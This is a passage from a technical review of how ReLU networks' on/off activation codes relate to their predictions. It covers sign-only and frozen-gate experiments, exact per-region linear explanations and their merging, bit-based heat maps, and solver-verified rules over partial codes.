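This is a good reason to restore the signs if the question is whether a network needs anything beyond its code. But the argument about flips applies only to the units the researchers flip. The magnitudes in later layers change as well, so the experiment tests the loss of both signs and magnitudes. Two more experiments would make the comparison fairer, one that lets random magnitudes change later signs and one that flips signs in only one layer.

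### Where the restored code comes from

Restoring the signs also restores information that the magnitudes supplied. In the example with h4, suppose a researcher randomises the first-layer magnitudes and then restores h4's original bit. The network's output is correct for both (0.8, 0.6) and (1.2, 0.9), even though both have the first-layer code 111 and only the magnitudes could have distinguished them. Without the restored bit, h4 would receive the same kind of random input in both cases, so its state could not show which input was given.

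When α is 1, the problem is more general. In a fully connected network, the last hidden layer's signs come from the undisturbed run and its magnitudes are random, so randomising the earlier layers has no effect on the output. The experiment therefore only passes the original last-layer code, multiplied by noise, through the network's own output weights. The same holds for a ResNet if the output of its last block is among the randomised layers, as the description of the experiment implies.

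This test is still more informative than nearest neighbours because it shows that the output layer can use the code. But it does not show that a network could run on signs alone from start to finish, because the undisturbed run used the magnitudes in every layer to produce the code.

Göring and colleagues attribute the ResNet result to the connections that carry each block's input past the block. The result may also arise because a ResNet averages each channel over all image positions before the output layer, which removes much of the noise from the random magnitudes.

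### Replacing magnitudes with their averages

A less harsh replacement than a random number is the unit's average magnitude in its current state, on or off. This is the guess with the smallest mean squared error if we know only that state. For a ReLU, the average is 0 when the unit is off and its average positive activation when it is on. Göring and colleagues define a sign-only version of a network by making this replacement in the last hidden layer. These averages scale with the unit, unlike random numbers from a fixed distribution, so rescaling a unit cannot change the result.

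On SVHN, fully connected SiLU networks with at least six hidden layers and 64 units per layer chose the same class as their sign-only versions for more than 90% of test images. Keeping only the signs therefore lowered accuracy by at most ten points, whereas random magnitudes lowered it by about 32 points in a SiLU network on the same dataset. With one hidden layer, the two versions agreed on fewer than 35% of images at every width. This comparison is probably the paper's clearest evidence that the last layer's magnitudes matter little in deep networks, although the code again comes from an undisturbed run.

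Göring and colleagues also prove a bound on how often the full network and its sign-only version disagree. If the full network chooses class a and c is another class, the full network's margin F is its score for a minus its score for c. G is the corresponding margin for the sign-only version, and R = F − G is the part that the magnitudes contribute beyond their averages.

1. If the sign-only version chooses c instead of a, then F is positive and G is zero or negative. Since R = F − G, the absolute value of R must be at least as large as that of G.
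2. Among inputs with the same last-layer code and the same prediction a, G is constant and only R varies. Let r² be the mean of R² over these inputs. By Chebyshev's inequality, in the version for distance from zero, the probability that |R| ≥ |G| is at most r²/G².
3. Define the score for class c as |G|/r, and let Z be the lowest score among all the other classes. The probability of a disagreement involving c is then at most 1/Z².
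4. With C classes there are C − 1 alternatives. The probability that any of them causes a disagreement is at most the sum of their probabilities, or (C − 1)/Z².

Averaging over all inputs gives

share of disagreements ≤ (C − 1) × average of 1/Z².

The proof assumes that exact ties between classes have zero probability. For ten classes and a score of 10 on every input, the bound is 9/100, or 9%. With a score of 5 it is 36%, and with a score of 3 it reaches 100% and is uninformative.

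Low scores strongly affect the average. If Z were 10 for 95% of inputs and 1 for the other 5%, the bound would be about 54%. In a selection of SiLU networks with 6 or 12 hidden layers trained on CIFAR-10, median scores ranged from about 4 to 10. For tanh networks they were about 0.5, so the bound is useless there, even though randomising the magnitudes barely affected a tanh network.

The bound suggests why width might help. If most units favour the chosen class, the sign-only margin grows in proportion to the number of units d. Independent deviations from the averages partly cancel, so their total grows only as √d, and the score, which is the ratio of the two, also grows as √d. However, this argument needs the deviations to be independent, and they are least so in the widest networks. Göring and colleagues found average correlations of up to about 0.6 between the deviations of different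 units in layers of 512 units or more, compared with at most 0.10 in layers of up to 256.

Saturation also makes r hard to calculate, because the calculation requires many inputs with the same code, and in a wide network almost every input has its own. Göring and colleagues therefore estimate r from the variance of each unit separately, as though the deviations were uncorrelated. With this estimate, the score is a useful diagnostic, but its values in their experiments are not a guaranteed limit on disagreement.

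### Training networks to keep codes of the same class apart

All these interventions act on trained networks. Göring and colleagues also changed the codes during training, by adding a penalty when images of the same class have similar codes. Gradient descent cannot use the bits directly because they do not change gradually, so they replaced each bit with a steep sigmoid of the pre-activation, which is near 0 for off units and near 1 for on units. They joined these values into one vector per image and scaled it to length 1. The penalty is the average of (gᵢ·gⱼ)² over pairs of images from the same class, where gᵢ is the vector for image i, multiplied by a weight that rises to 500 over 200 epochs.

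They trained fully connected networks with eight layers of 1,024 units on SVHN for up to 2,500 epochs. With ReLU, SiLU or GELU, training accuracy was at least 97%, but test accuracy fell sharply. For SiLU it was about 40%, compared with 82.6% for a network of the same size trained normally. On average, only 34% of the five training codes nearest to each training image's code belonged to the same class as the image. Among normally trained networks of many sizes, those with a higher percentage tended to have higher test accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.834). Halving the weight of the penalty gave a similar result.

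The experiment shows that a network can fit its training data without giving images of the same class similar codes, and that such a network generalises badly. Göring and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty may also affect other properties.

In a ReLU network, a penalty that pushes apart the codes of same-class images also pushes apart their continuous activations. The penalty is lowest when two images of the same class have no active units in common, which makes the inner product of their activation vectors 0. The drop in test accuracy could therefore come from either change. A useful control would be a penalty that makes magnitudes differ among units that both images activate.

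Göring and colleagues tested only small image classifiers, trained on MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They leave open whether their findings extend to larger systems, language models or tasks with numerical outputs.

### Writing the output as a sum over paths

In an ordinary ReLU network, the same weights determine whether a unit is on and what value it passes on. Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, separate these roles with a formula for the whole network. A path starts at one input, passes through one unit in each hidden layer and ends at the output. It is active if every unit on it is on. For a network without biases,

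f(x) = Σ over paths p of x(p)·A(x,p)·v(p),

where x(p) is the value of the input at the start of the path, A(x,p) is 1 if the path is active and 0 otherwise, and v(p) is the product of the weights along it. The code determines A, and the weights determine v.

The formula comes from multiplying out the layers. Each unit's output is its gate times a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, so substituting one layer into the next produces one product for every route through the network. A bias can be treated as the weight on an additional input that is always 1. The three-unit network then has five paths with nonzero weights:

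| Path | Product of weights | Active when |
|---|---|---|
| x1 → h1 → f | 1 | h1 is on |
| x2 → h2 → f | 1 | h2 is on |
| x1 → h3 → f | −2 | h3 is on |
| x2 → h3 → f | −2 | h3 is on |
| 1 → h3 → f | 2 | h3 is on |

For code 110, only the paths through h1 and h2 are active, so f = x1 + x2. For code 111, all five paths are active, so f = x1 + x2 − 2·x1 − 2·x2 + 2 = 2 − x1 − x2, as before.

One of the networks that Lakshminarayanan and Singh trained on MNIST has 784 inputs and four hidden layers of 128 units, which gives 784 × 128⁴, or about 210 billion, paths to each output. These paths depend on only about 150,000 weights, so training cannot adjust them independently.

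The path formula also gives a measure of similarity between two inputs, which is their inner product multiplied by the number of paths from each input node that are active for both. In a fully connected network, this number is the product, over the layers, of the number of units that are on for both inputs. Small differences between codes in each layer therefore multiply into a larger difference in active paths. If two inputs each switch on 64 units in each of four layers and share 48 of them in each layer, they share 75% of their active units but only 0.75⁴, or 32%, of their active paths.

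Lakshminarayanan and Singh prove that this similarity governs learning when the gates are frozen, the layers are infinitely wide and the weights start at random values independent of the gates. At the start of training, a small training step on one input then changes the output for another in proportion to the similarity between the two inputs. In this setting, the codes affect learning only through the active paths that inputs share.

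### Retraining the weights with the gates frozen

Fiat, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Decoupling Gating from Linearity*, give each unit two sets of weights, u for the gate and w for the output, so that one can be trained without the other. The unit outputs w·x if u·x is zero or positive, and 0 otherwise. Gradient descent cannot train u, because a small change in u almost never changes whether the gate is open, so they set u at random and train only w. The gates still vary from input to input, but training does not change which inputs open them.

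With one hidden layer, these networks did nearly as well as ordinary ReLU networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Fiat and colleagues show the results in graphs without stating the accuracies. They also tried a parity task, in which the network has to decide whether a list of 100 numbers, each 1 or −1, contains an even number of −1s. Both kinds of network performed at chance.

The advantage of ReLU was clearer when the networks had to memorise random numbers and had too few units to do so perfectly. A network with random gates then needed about twice as many units to match a ReLU network. Fiat and colleagues also prove that random gates are competitive when the network is so wide that training barely moves its weights. An ordinary ReLU network that wide also hardly changes its gates during training.

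Random gates do less well in deeper networks. In *Deep Gated Networks*, which predates the paper with the path formula, Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020) report about 96.5% accuracy on MNIST with random gates and 98.5% with ordinary ReLUs. They also tried the reverse on CIFAR-10, freezing random weights and training only the gates, and reached 56%. That is much better than the 39% reached by a network with every gate permanently open, which can compute only linear functions, but well short of the 71% reached by a ReLU network, in which both weights and gates are trained.

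Their later paper tests whether the gates of a trained network are useful to a new set of weights. The experiment uses two networks of the same shape, which both receive the image:

1. A gate network decides which units are on.
2. A value network computes its own pre-activations and multiplies each one by the corresponding bit from the gate network. Its output is the prediction.
3. The value network starts with random weights and learns the task while the gate network stays frozen.

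The gate network is either random or a copy of a trained ReLU network. In another condition, the researchers trained both networks together, using soft gates between 0 and 1 so that gradient descent could adjust them. The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs. SGD and Adam are training algorithms. An ordinary ReLU network is more accurate than one with random gates, and the last column gives the share of that gap that the trained gates close.

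| Data, network and training | Random gates | Trained gates, frozen | Soft gates, trained separately | Ordinary ReLU | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, SGD | 95.85 | 97.10 | 97.86 | 97.85 | 63% |
| MNIST, fully connected, Adam | 96.02 | 97.82 | 98.22 | 98.14 | 85% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, SGD | 58.92 | 63.06 | 63.21 | 67.02 | 51% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, Adam | 64.86 | 71.40 | 69.45 | 72.43 | 86% |
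| CIFAR-10, convolutional with average pooling, SGD | 67.36 | 78.52 | 74.57 | 78.90 | 97% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional with average pooling, Adam | 67.09 | 79.68 | 77.12 | 80.32 | 95% |

Lakshminarayanan and Singh conclude that almost all the information a ReLU network learns is in its gates. The last two rows fit this conclusion well, but in the convolutional network without pooling, trained with SGD, the gates close only half the gap. These figures use the best test accuracy reached during each run, so they are slightly optimistic.

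The gates also kept improving during training. Using the pooling network and Adam, the researchers copied the gates every 10 epochs and trained a new value network for each copy. Accuracy was 67.09% with random gates, 72% with the gates from epoch 10, and 79.43% with those from epoch 60. The changes after epoch 10 therefore added about seven points, which qualifies the view of Srivastava and colleagues that later training mostly adjusts the weights.

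Freezing the gates avoids negated activations and random magnitudes, but it shares a weakness with restoring the code. The gate network is a complete trained network, and its own magnitudes at every layer determine which units of the next layer are on. The value network then learns from the labels how to use the resulting bits, so the test is similar to decoding with a very powerful classifier. The results with trained gates show that the original weights are largely replaceable once their gates are known, but not that the original network worked from its gates alone or that the value network could work without its own magnitudes.

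Fixed gates can also help explain how a network learns. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) compares small ReLU networks with networks whose gating patterns stay constant throughout training. Its task has a parameter that takes it from linearly separable to requiring a nonlinear solution, and the paper considers two gating patterns, one suited to each kind of solution. The ReLU network's error followed the same curve as that of whichever gated network learned faster. The faster pattern changed at a particular value of the parameter, and the ReLU network's behaviour changed with it. These two fixed patterns were enough to predict the whole course of training, but the researchers could choose them by hand because the task was so simple.

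## Explaining predictions with the linear function of each region

An input's code determines the affine function that a ReLU network applies to it, so anyone who has the weights can write the prediction as an exact formula:

1. Run the input through the network and record which units are on in every hidden layer.
2. Delete the units that are off, along with the weights leading into and out of them.
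3. Multiply the reduced weight matrices to get one coefficient for each input value, and carry the biases through the same layers to get a constant.
4. Multiply each coefficient by its input value. These products and the constant add up to the output.

In the three-unit network from the first section, the formula is 2 − x1 − x2 for (0.8, 0.6), where all the units are on, and x1 + x2 for (0.3, 0.4), where h3 is off. The coefficient of x1 is −1 for the first input and +1 for the second, so a small increase in x1 lowers the first output and raises the second.

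These coefficients are the gradient of the output with respect to the input, which standard software computes without multiplying the matrices explicitly. Unlike the gradient, the code identifies the other inputs to which the same formula applies.

### Where the formula stops being exact

The formula is exact throughout the region, and we can calculate how far the region extends around an input. The distance to the boundary where a unit switches is the absolute value of its pre-activation divided by the length of the pre-activation's gradient. The formula holds within the smallest of these distances. For (0.8, 0.6), the nearest boundary is h3's, at a distance of 0.4/√2, or about 0.28.

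Beyond the boundary, the coefficients can change completely. The inputs (0.4, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.6) are only 0.14 apart, and the output is 0.9 for both, but the coefficients are +1 at the first input and −1 at the second. Someone asking how to raise the output would get opposite answers for the two inputs.

The products in step 4 also do not measure the effect of removing an input value. At (0.8, 0.6), the output is 0.6 and x1 contributes −0.8. Setting x1 to 0 leaves the output at 0.6 rather than raising it to 1.4, because h3 switches off along the way and a different formula then applies.

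### Extracting the formulas for a whole dataset

Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, built a toolkit for auditing networks with these formulas. Two of them worked at the bank Wells Fargo, and they wanted credit models whose workings a bank could check against its knowledge of lending. They contrast their approach with LIME and SHAP, two popular explanation methods that give approximate results, which vary with how the method perturbs the input.

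There are far too many possible codes to check, so Sudjianto and colleagues extract only those that training examples produce. The table gives the results for three datasets. The networks have four hidden layers of 40 units, except the one for the Boston data, which has two layers of 20.

| Data | Training examples | Regions containing them | Regions with one example or one class |
|---|---|---|---|
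| Points on two noisy circles | 1,600 | 530 | 84.9% |
| Boston house prices | about 405 | 155 | 52.9% |
| Home-equity credit | about 7,900 | 7,423 | 98.2% |

The credit data has 0.94 regions per training example, so the codes are close to saturation, and most applicants have a formula that applies to no other applicant in the data. Each of these formulas is an exact account of one prediction, but an auditor cannot read thousands of them.

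Sudjianto and colleagues consider a region's formula unreliable if the region contains only one example or one class, and they attribute such regions to oversized networks. But the coefficients still describe the network exactly, and they come from weights that all the training examples influenced. These regions lack enough varied data to check the coefficients against. A region with only one class isn't necessarily a fault, since a good classifier should have many such regions away from its decision boundary.

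Another diagnostic compares each formula's performance inside its own region with its performance on all the training data. For classification, the measure is AUC, the probability that a model scores a random member of the positive class above a random member of the other class. Chance is 0.5. In the circles data, the formula for one region of 60 points had an AUC of 0.916 in that region and 0.496 on all the training data. The near-chance overall score is expected, because no straight line can separate a circle from a larger one around it.

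In the credit data, several formulas did better on the whole dataset than in their own regions, which Sudjianto and colleagues call extraordinary extrapolation. A simpler explanation may be that applicants in the same region resemble one another, so they are harder to rank than applicants from the whole dataset.

### Merging regions with similar formulas

To reduce the number of formulas, Sudjianto and colleagues group nearby regions whose linear functions have similar coefficients and constants. Like the functional quotient described earlier, this grouping compares what the regions compute. They then merge groups with too few examples (a threshold of 30, for instance) into larger neighbouring groups and fit a new linear model to the labels in each group.

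Over 100 repetitions, the method reduced the credit network to an average of 1.6 linear models, with a test AUC of 0.805 compared with the network's 0.800. The paper concludes that an ordinary logistic regression would suffice for the credit data. For the circles data, the method averaged 9.4 linear models, and AUC fell from 0.917 to 0.872.

They also tested the method on predicting mortgage defaults from 55 variables. A network with two layers of five units each had 62 regions, and merging these into three groups raised the test AUC from 0.832 to 0.839. The largest group held 85% of the loans, and the main factors there were the borrower's credit score and the loan's size relative to the property's value. In a group where 90% of the loans defaulted, the most important variable was whether the borrower was already behind on payments.

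These three formulas are readable and accurate, but they no longer explain the original network. The refitting step uses the loans' actual outcomes instead of the network's outputs, so it produces a new model that keeps the original network's regions. A bank could reasonably use the new model. If it kept the original network, the formulas would not give the exact reasons for any of that network's decisions.

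### When the region explains more than the coefficients

It is also possible to limit the number of regions during training. Picchiotti and Gori (2021), in *Clustering-Based Interpretation of Deep ReLU Network*, group inputs by their exact codes and keep the codes few by using tiny networks and penalising activity. In a simulation, they gave a network ten true-or-false variables, of which three determined the answer:

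(v1 AND v3) OR (v2 AND NOT v3).

The network had hidden layers of four and two units and reached 100% accuracy on 100,000 examples. Its codes formed three clusters:

| Cluster | Members | Output | Coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| All units off | Every example where the answer is no | No | All zero |
| Different first-layer unit on, both last-layer units on | v1 and v3 true | Yes | Positive for v1, zero for v2 |
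| Another first-layer unit on, both last-layer units on | v2 true, v3 false | Yes | Positive for v2, zero for v1 |

The clusters match the two parts of the rule, and the coefficients identify the right variables. However, v1 is true for every member of the second cluster, so its coefficient cannot explain any difference between them. In the first cluster, the output is constant and the coefficients don't explain it. The conditions that put an example in its cluster explain the answer.

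When Picchiotti and Gori trained the network without the activity penalty, it still solved the task but had eight clusters, one for each combination of the three relevant variables. The number of regions therefore depends on how a network was trained as well as on the rule it learned. Picchiotti and Gori say that a large number of clusters would probably limit the method, and they warn that coefficients are hard to interpret as importance when inputs are strongly correlated or there are very many of them.

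In the second example, a network of the same size predicted the survival of Titanic passengers with 77% accuracy and had three clusters. One contained only women in first class, 16% of the passengers, and the network predicted that all of them survived. Age had a positive coefficient in this cluster and a negative one in the others. Within this cluster, though, age could change only the predicted probability, not the predicted outcome.

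### Neighbouring regions can be nearly the same

Merging loses little if neighbouring regions have nearly the same function. *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* (Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues, 2022) studies this by comparing the number of regions along a path through input space with absolute deviation, a measure of how far the network's output departs from a straight line. On each straight segment of the path, absolute deviation is the area between the actual output and a line joining the outputs at the two ends.

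In the three-unit network, the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 1) crosses two regions and has an absolute deviation of 0.71. If the output weight on h3 were −0.1 instead of −2, the segment would still cross two regions, but the deviation would be only 0.035. The two networks are equally nonlinear by region count, although the second is almost linear along this segment.

Gamba and colleagues trained an eight-layer VGG network and a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They shifted each of 1,024 training images around a small circle and joined the shifted versions with straight segments. The rank correlation between the number of regions and absolute deviation ranged from −0.15 to 0.27. Adding noise to 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels increased the deviation on every path in both networks, but it increased the number of regions on 95% of paths for ResNet18 and on none for VGG.

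Gamba and colleagues then varied the width of ResNet18, with noise in 20% of the labels. Wider networks always had more regions. But deviation peaked at the width where the network first fitted all the training labels, and fell in wider networks, as did the test error. They conclude that neighbouring regions become more alike in large networks.

This is encouraging for merging, but the evidence covers only outputs along particular paths. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so two functions can agree along one path while their coefficients differ in other directions. The functional quotient, which compares whole matrices, merged almost nothing in networks with 50 units per layer. A merged formula may therefore predict the output well even where its coefficients are wrong.

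### REALM

Cheng, Na and Li presented the most developed of these merging methods in September 2026. REALM (Cheng, Na and Li, 2026) groups regions by their codes instead of their formulas, and works in three stages:

1. Train a student network with one wide hidden layer to imitate the original network, the teacher. The student had 256 hidden units for tables of data and 512 for images.
2. Cluster the student's codes into K groups, called regimes.
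3. Fit one linear model in each regime. Separately, train a logistic regression, the explanatory gate, to predict an input's regime from its features.

The distance between an input's code and the centre of regime k is

D_k = (1/n) Σ a_j·(s_j − μ_kj)²,

where n is the number of hidden units, s_j is the bit of unit j and μ_kj is the centre's value for that unit. The weight a_j is 1 for units that are off and between 2 and 10 for units that are on, so mismatches on active units count for more. Each regime's share in the prediction is proportional to exp(−β·D_k). With β = 150, a regime that is closer by 0.02 gets about 20 times the share, so a single linear model usually produces most of the prediction.

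The table compares REALM with the student, the teacher and a single linear model. The score is root-mean-square error (lower is better) for bike rentals and house prices, and AUC for forest type. All scores are averages over five runs.

| Data | Regimes | One linear model | REALM | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly bike rentals | 50 | 203.5 | 142.3 | 90.4 | 89.5 |
| California house prices | 150 | 0.830 | 0.608 | 0.525 | 0.515 |
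| Forest type | 30 | 0.937 | 0.963 | 0.991 | 0.995 |

REALM closes 45% to 70% of the accuracy gap between a single linear model and the teacher. The student is almost as accurate as the teacher, so most of the remaining gap comes from replacing the student's many regions with a few linear models. For bike rentals, this replacement raises the error by 57%.

Cheng and colleagues say that the student stays approximately affine within each regime, and cite REALM's performance as evidence. The bike result is hard to reconcile with this claim. The linear models are also fitted mainly to the true labels, so their accuracy is at best indirect evidence about the student. A more direct test would measure how closely each linear model agrees with the student's outputs.

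Grouping by code is also risky because similar codes can have very different formulas. In the three-unit network, 110 and 111 differ in one bit, but their coefficients have opposite signs. If inputs were spread evenly over the square between (0, 0) and (1, 1), the best single linear model for these two regions would have coefficients of zero and a constant of 2/3. In that model, neither input would affect the output, although both affect the network's output everywhere in the square.

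The explanatory gate addresses why an input belongs to its group, which the coefficients alone don't explain in the Boolean example. It recovered the regimes almost perfectly for bike rentals (AUC 0.988) and forest type (AUC 1.000), but reached an AUC of only 0.738 for house prices, where there were 150 regimes. Letting the gate choose the regime and refitting the linear models made little difference to accuracy, with a loss of at most 1.6% on any dataset.

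The linear models still require careful interpretation. They keep nearly all their inputs, an average of 17.3 out of 19 in the largest regime for bike rentals. Some coefficients also change sign between regimes, such as the one for the age of houses, which is +0.74 in one regime and −0.33 in another. Cheng and colleagues interpret such changes as different local rules, but these coefficients come from a single run, and with about 88 training examples per regime on average, some may be poorly determined.

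REALM was also tested on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and photographs of flowers. It nearly matched the teacher on MNIST, and the CIFAR-10 regimes grouped dogs by pose and trucks by viewpoint. For images, however, the linear models take hundreds or thousands of learned features as inputs, so their coefficients do not refer directly to pixels. An explanation of an image classifier usually has to show where in the image the evidence is.

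### Heat maps from on/off codes

A class activation map (CAM) is a sum of the channels in the last convolutional layer, each multiplied by the output layer's weight for that channel and a chosen class, as *Class-Weighted Convolutional Features for Visual Instance Search* (2017) describes. Enlarging this sum to the size of the image gives a heat map of the areas that support the class. Grad-CAM extends the method to other architectures by using gradients as weights. Score-CAM instead weights each channel by the class score from an extra run of the network, according to *Overview of Class Activation Maps for Visualization Explainability* (2023).

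Jung and colleagues also built OnOff-CAM, which is Grad-CAM with the last convolutional layer's activations replaced by their bits, so that a single very strong activation can't dominate the map. Suppose two channels both have a weight of 1, and their activations are 6 and 0 at one position and 2 and 1 at another. With magnitudes, the first position scores 6 and the second 3. With bits, the scores are 1 and 2, so the second position becomes the more important one.

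The experiments used VGG16, GoogLeNet and ResNet18, all trained on ImageNet. One test removes pixels from the image in order of their rank in the map, once from the highest down and once from the lowest up, and measures the area between the two accuracy curves. The ordinary map did best on all three networks, with OnOff-CAM close behind.

In the other test, they tiled four photographs into one image and produced a map for each photograph's class. A map counted as correct if the photograph of that class had the highest average importance.

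| Network | Ordinary activations (%) | OnOff-CAM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 96.99 | 97.44 |
| GoogLeNet | 95.94 | 97.71 |
| ResNet18 | 96.25 | 97.21 |

OnOff-CAM did slightly better each time, over 20,000 cases per network. But the test only requires finding the correct quarter of an image, so it provides little evidence about finer detail. The method also still uses the magnitudes, because replacing the activations leaves the gradient weights unchanged.

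*Binarized activations for post-hoc interpretability and representation analysis in deep neural networks* (Jamil, 2025), a doctoral thesis at Colorado State University, introduces Quant-CAM, which also builds heat maps from bits, and extends it to transformers. The university has embargoed the full thesis until January 2028, but the public abstract summarises the main results using deletion and insertion scores.

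To compute a deletion score, a researcher removes pixels a few at a time, starting with those the map ranks highest, and plots the network's confidence in the class. The score is the area under this curve. Confidence drops quickly if the map is good, so a lower score is better. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first. Confidence then rises quickly if the map is good, so a higher score is better. In both tests, the network receives damaged images unlike those it was trained on, which may also change its confidence.

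Jamil reports that on ResNet-50, Quant-CAM beat Score-CAM by 8% on deletion and 2% on insertion, and was competitive with gradient-based maps. It was also more than 100 times faster than Score-CAM, taking minutes instead of hours. Most of that speedup probably comes from running the network fewer times rather than from using bits. Score-CAM needs a separate run for each of the 2,048 channels in ResNet-50's last convolutional layer, so ordinary Grad-CAM is also much faster.

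*Dual Graphs of Polyhedral Decompositions for the Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2022) suggests replacing each bit with a small integer that records which range the activation falls in, which keeps more information than the bit but less than the full magnitude. A heat map could then distinguish weak responses from strong ones, but rescaling a unit could move its activations into a different range unless the ranges were rescaled too.

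Unlike the linear function of a region, these bit-based maps do not give the output exactly. If a network averages each channel before a linear output layer, the average of an ordinary class activation map equals the class score apart from the bias. Replacing the activations with bits breaks this equality, though the resulting map can still show where the evidence for a class lies.

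## Partial codes that guarantee an output

A region's formula is exact but applies to only one code, and in a wide network almost every input has its own code. A partial code covers more inputs because it fixes the state of some units and leaves the others free. It can be the condition of a rule of the form "if these units are on and those are off, the output has property P." A solver can prove that some of these rules have no exceptions.

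In the three-unit network, the condition "h3 is off" guarantees that f ≥ 0, because f is then h1 + h2 and neither term can be negative. The condition covers the regions of four codes (000, 100, 010 and 110), which together form the half-plane x1 + x2 ≤ 1. When h3 is on, f can be positive, as at (0.8, 0.6), where it is 0.6, or negative, as at (2, 2), where it is −2. The condition is therefore sufficient for f ≥ 0 but not necessary.

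A rule about a deeper layer can group inputs that lie far apart. If the network has an extra unit h4 = ReLU(f − 0.5), the condition "h4 is on" guarantees that f > 0.5. The inputs (0.9, −5) and (−5, 0.9) both meet this condition but their midpoint does not, so the set of inputs the rule covers is not convex.

### Finding rules with a decision tree and proving them with a solver

Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, find such rules in six steps:

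1. Run the network on many inputs. For each one, record the bits of a chosen layer and whether the output has property P.
2. Train a decision tree to predict P from the bits, as Mouton and Davel did for classes.
3. Read off each path from the top of the tree to a leaf as a candidate rule. Discard it if any recorded input satisfies the conditions but lacks P.
4. Sort the remaining rules by support, the number of recorded inputs that satisfy the conditions.
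5. Ask a solver to find any possible input that satisfies the conditions but lacks P. If none exists, the rule is proved.
6. If the solver finds a counterexample, add every unit in the layer that has the same state for all the supporting inputs, and try again. If that fails, fix the whole layer to the code of one supporting input. If that fails too, discard the rule.

A rule can have the support of 100,000 recorded inputs and still fail on one that nobody recorded. A solver can prove that a rule never fails, but that rule may apply to almost no real inputs.

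Proving the guarantee takes the most computation. Fixing a unit's state replaces its ReLU with a linear constraint, but each unit left free can double the number of cases to check. According to *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), solvers can check such guarantees exactly for ReLU networks but often use approximate bounds to save time. If the bounds are too loose, the solver may fail to prove a guarantee that holds.

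Gopinath and colleagues' second method starts from the full code of one input. It frees whole layers, beginning with the last, until the proof fails. It then restores the last layer it freed and frees that layer's units one at a time. The resulting rule covers a convex set of inputs because it includes every unit that feeds into any unit it constrains.

### Results for aircraft and digits

The aircraft network comes from ACAS Xu, a system that advises drones how to turn to avoid a collision. The network has six hidden layers of 50 units and chooses among five advisories, including "clear of conflict". Gopinath and colleagues had 384,221 inputs with known labels. One rule for "clear of conflict" at the fifth layer had a support of 109,417 inputs, or 28% of the data.

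The solver could not prove this rule as the tree produced it. In about five minutes, it proved a longer version that fixed 48 of the layer's 50 units. Gopinath and colleagues do not report this version's support. The support stayed the same if they added only units that were constant across the supporting inputs, but it could have dropped greatly if they fixed the layer to one input's code.

They also combined the layer-5 rule with the full codes of the earlier layers. The solver proved all 3,600 of these longer rules, taking about a minute each, but the rules together covered only 5,532 inputs, about 1.5 per rule.

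A layer rule can also simplify other proofs. To show that every input in a set A leads to output B, it is enough to show that every input in A satisfies the rule and that the rule guarantees B. For one safety property, this cut the proof time from 31 minutes to 7. For another, whose proof had exceeded a 12-hour limit, Gopinath and colleagues split the work into parallel jobs, the longest of which took 2 hours and 10 minutes.

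On MNIST, they analysed a network with ten layers of ten units. A rule that fixed six units in the seventh layer had a support of 5,145 images for the digit 6. At the other extreme, a rule for the digit 9 fixed all 100 units and covered one image. (Some of the other supports must be wrong, such as 19,962 for the digit 0, since the training set has only about 6,000 images of each digit.)

Unproved rules can be useful where occasional errors are acceptable. In a larger MNIST network, Gopinath and colleagues used rules at an early layer to assign the class whenever the rules' conditions held, so those images could skip the remaining layers. Using rules that were at least 98% accurate on validation images cut running time by 22% and lowered accuracy from 99.43% to 99.03%.

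*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) turns the method into a tool and demonstrates it on another MNIST network. One rule fixes the on/off states of 15 of a layer's 32 units and implies that the network outputs 2. It held for all 917 training images that met its condition, but its precision on test images was 94.66%, and it covered only 18% of the 2s. After 20 minutes, the solver had ruled out six of the nine other digits and run out of time on the remaining three. This partial proof applies only to inputs whose pixels and layer values stay within the ranges found among the supporting images.

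The tool also accepts thresholds other than zero. One rule with such thresholds, for the digit 5, took 15 seconds to prove and covered 78% of the test 5s, but it applies to a layer of ten units that appears to be the output layer, so it comes close to restating the prediction. For CLIP, a large model that matches images with captions, a rule with thresholds on six of 263,168 activations predicted a correct answer for all 277 training images that satisfied it, but its precision on test images was only 67%. With so many activations and fewer than 500 images, some rules will fit the training data by chance.

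### Using the units that a class usually switches on or off

Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, build one rule per class from units in all the hidden layers, without a decision tree. With a threshold δ of 0.99, for example, a unit must be on if at least 99% of the class's training images switch it on, and off if at most 1% do. All other units may be on or off. The tolerance, 1 − δ, is the largest share of the class's training images that can differ from the rule on any one fixed unit.

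Raising the tolerance makes the rule longer because more units qualify. It also lowers coverage, since an image must match every unit in the rule and each added unit can exclude more images. The table gives results on the 10,000 MNIST test images for a network with four layers of 256 units.

| Tolerance | 1s that satisfy the rule for 1 (of 1,135) | Other digits that satisfy it | Images that satisfy their own digit's rule (of 10,000) |
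|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,124 | 8 | 9,749 |
| 1% | 959 | 0 | 7,815 |
| 5% | 456 | 0 | 2,924 |
| 10% | 126 | 0 | 778 |

With a tolerance of 1%, the solver proved that whenever an input satisfies the rule for the digit 1, the network classifies it as a 1. This rule covers 84% of the test images of that digit. With no tolerance, the rule covers 99% of them but is too weak to guarantee that output. Even among inputs close to one reference image, the solver could exclude only two of the nine other digits.

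Verification researchers more often prove that a network's answer stays the same within a small box around a reference image, where each pixel may change by up to a fixed amount. Geng and colleagues found that such boxes around the training images covered none of the test images. Two real images of the same digit differ at some pixel by far more than solvers can usually certify. Partial codes avoid this problem because they do not require the images to have similar pixels.

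The abstract gives the 84% figure for MNIST in general, but the paper reports a proof over all inputs only for the digit 1, whose images are unusually alike. Geng and colleagues also proved that, with the 1% tolerance, no input can satisfy the rules of two digits at once, but they could construct such an input for any pair of digits when there was no tolerance.

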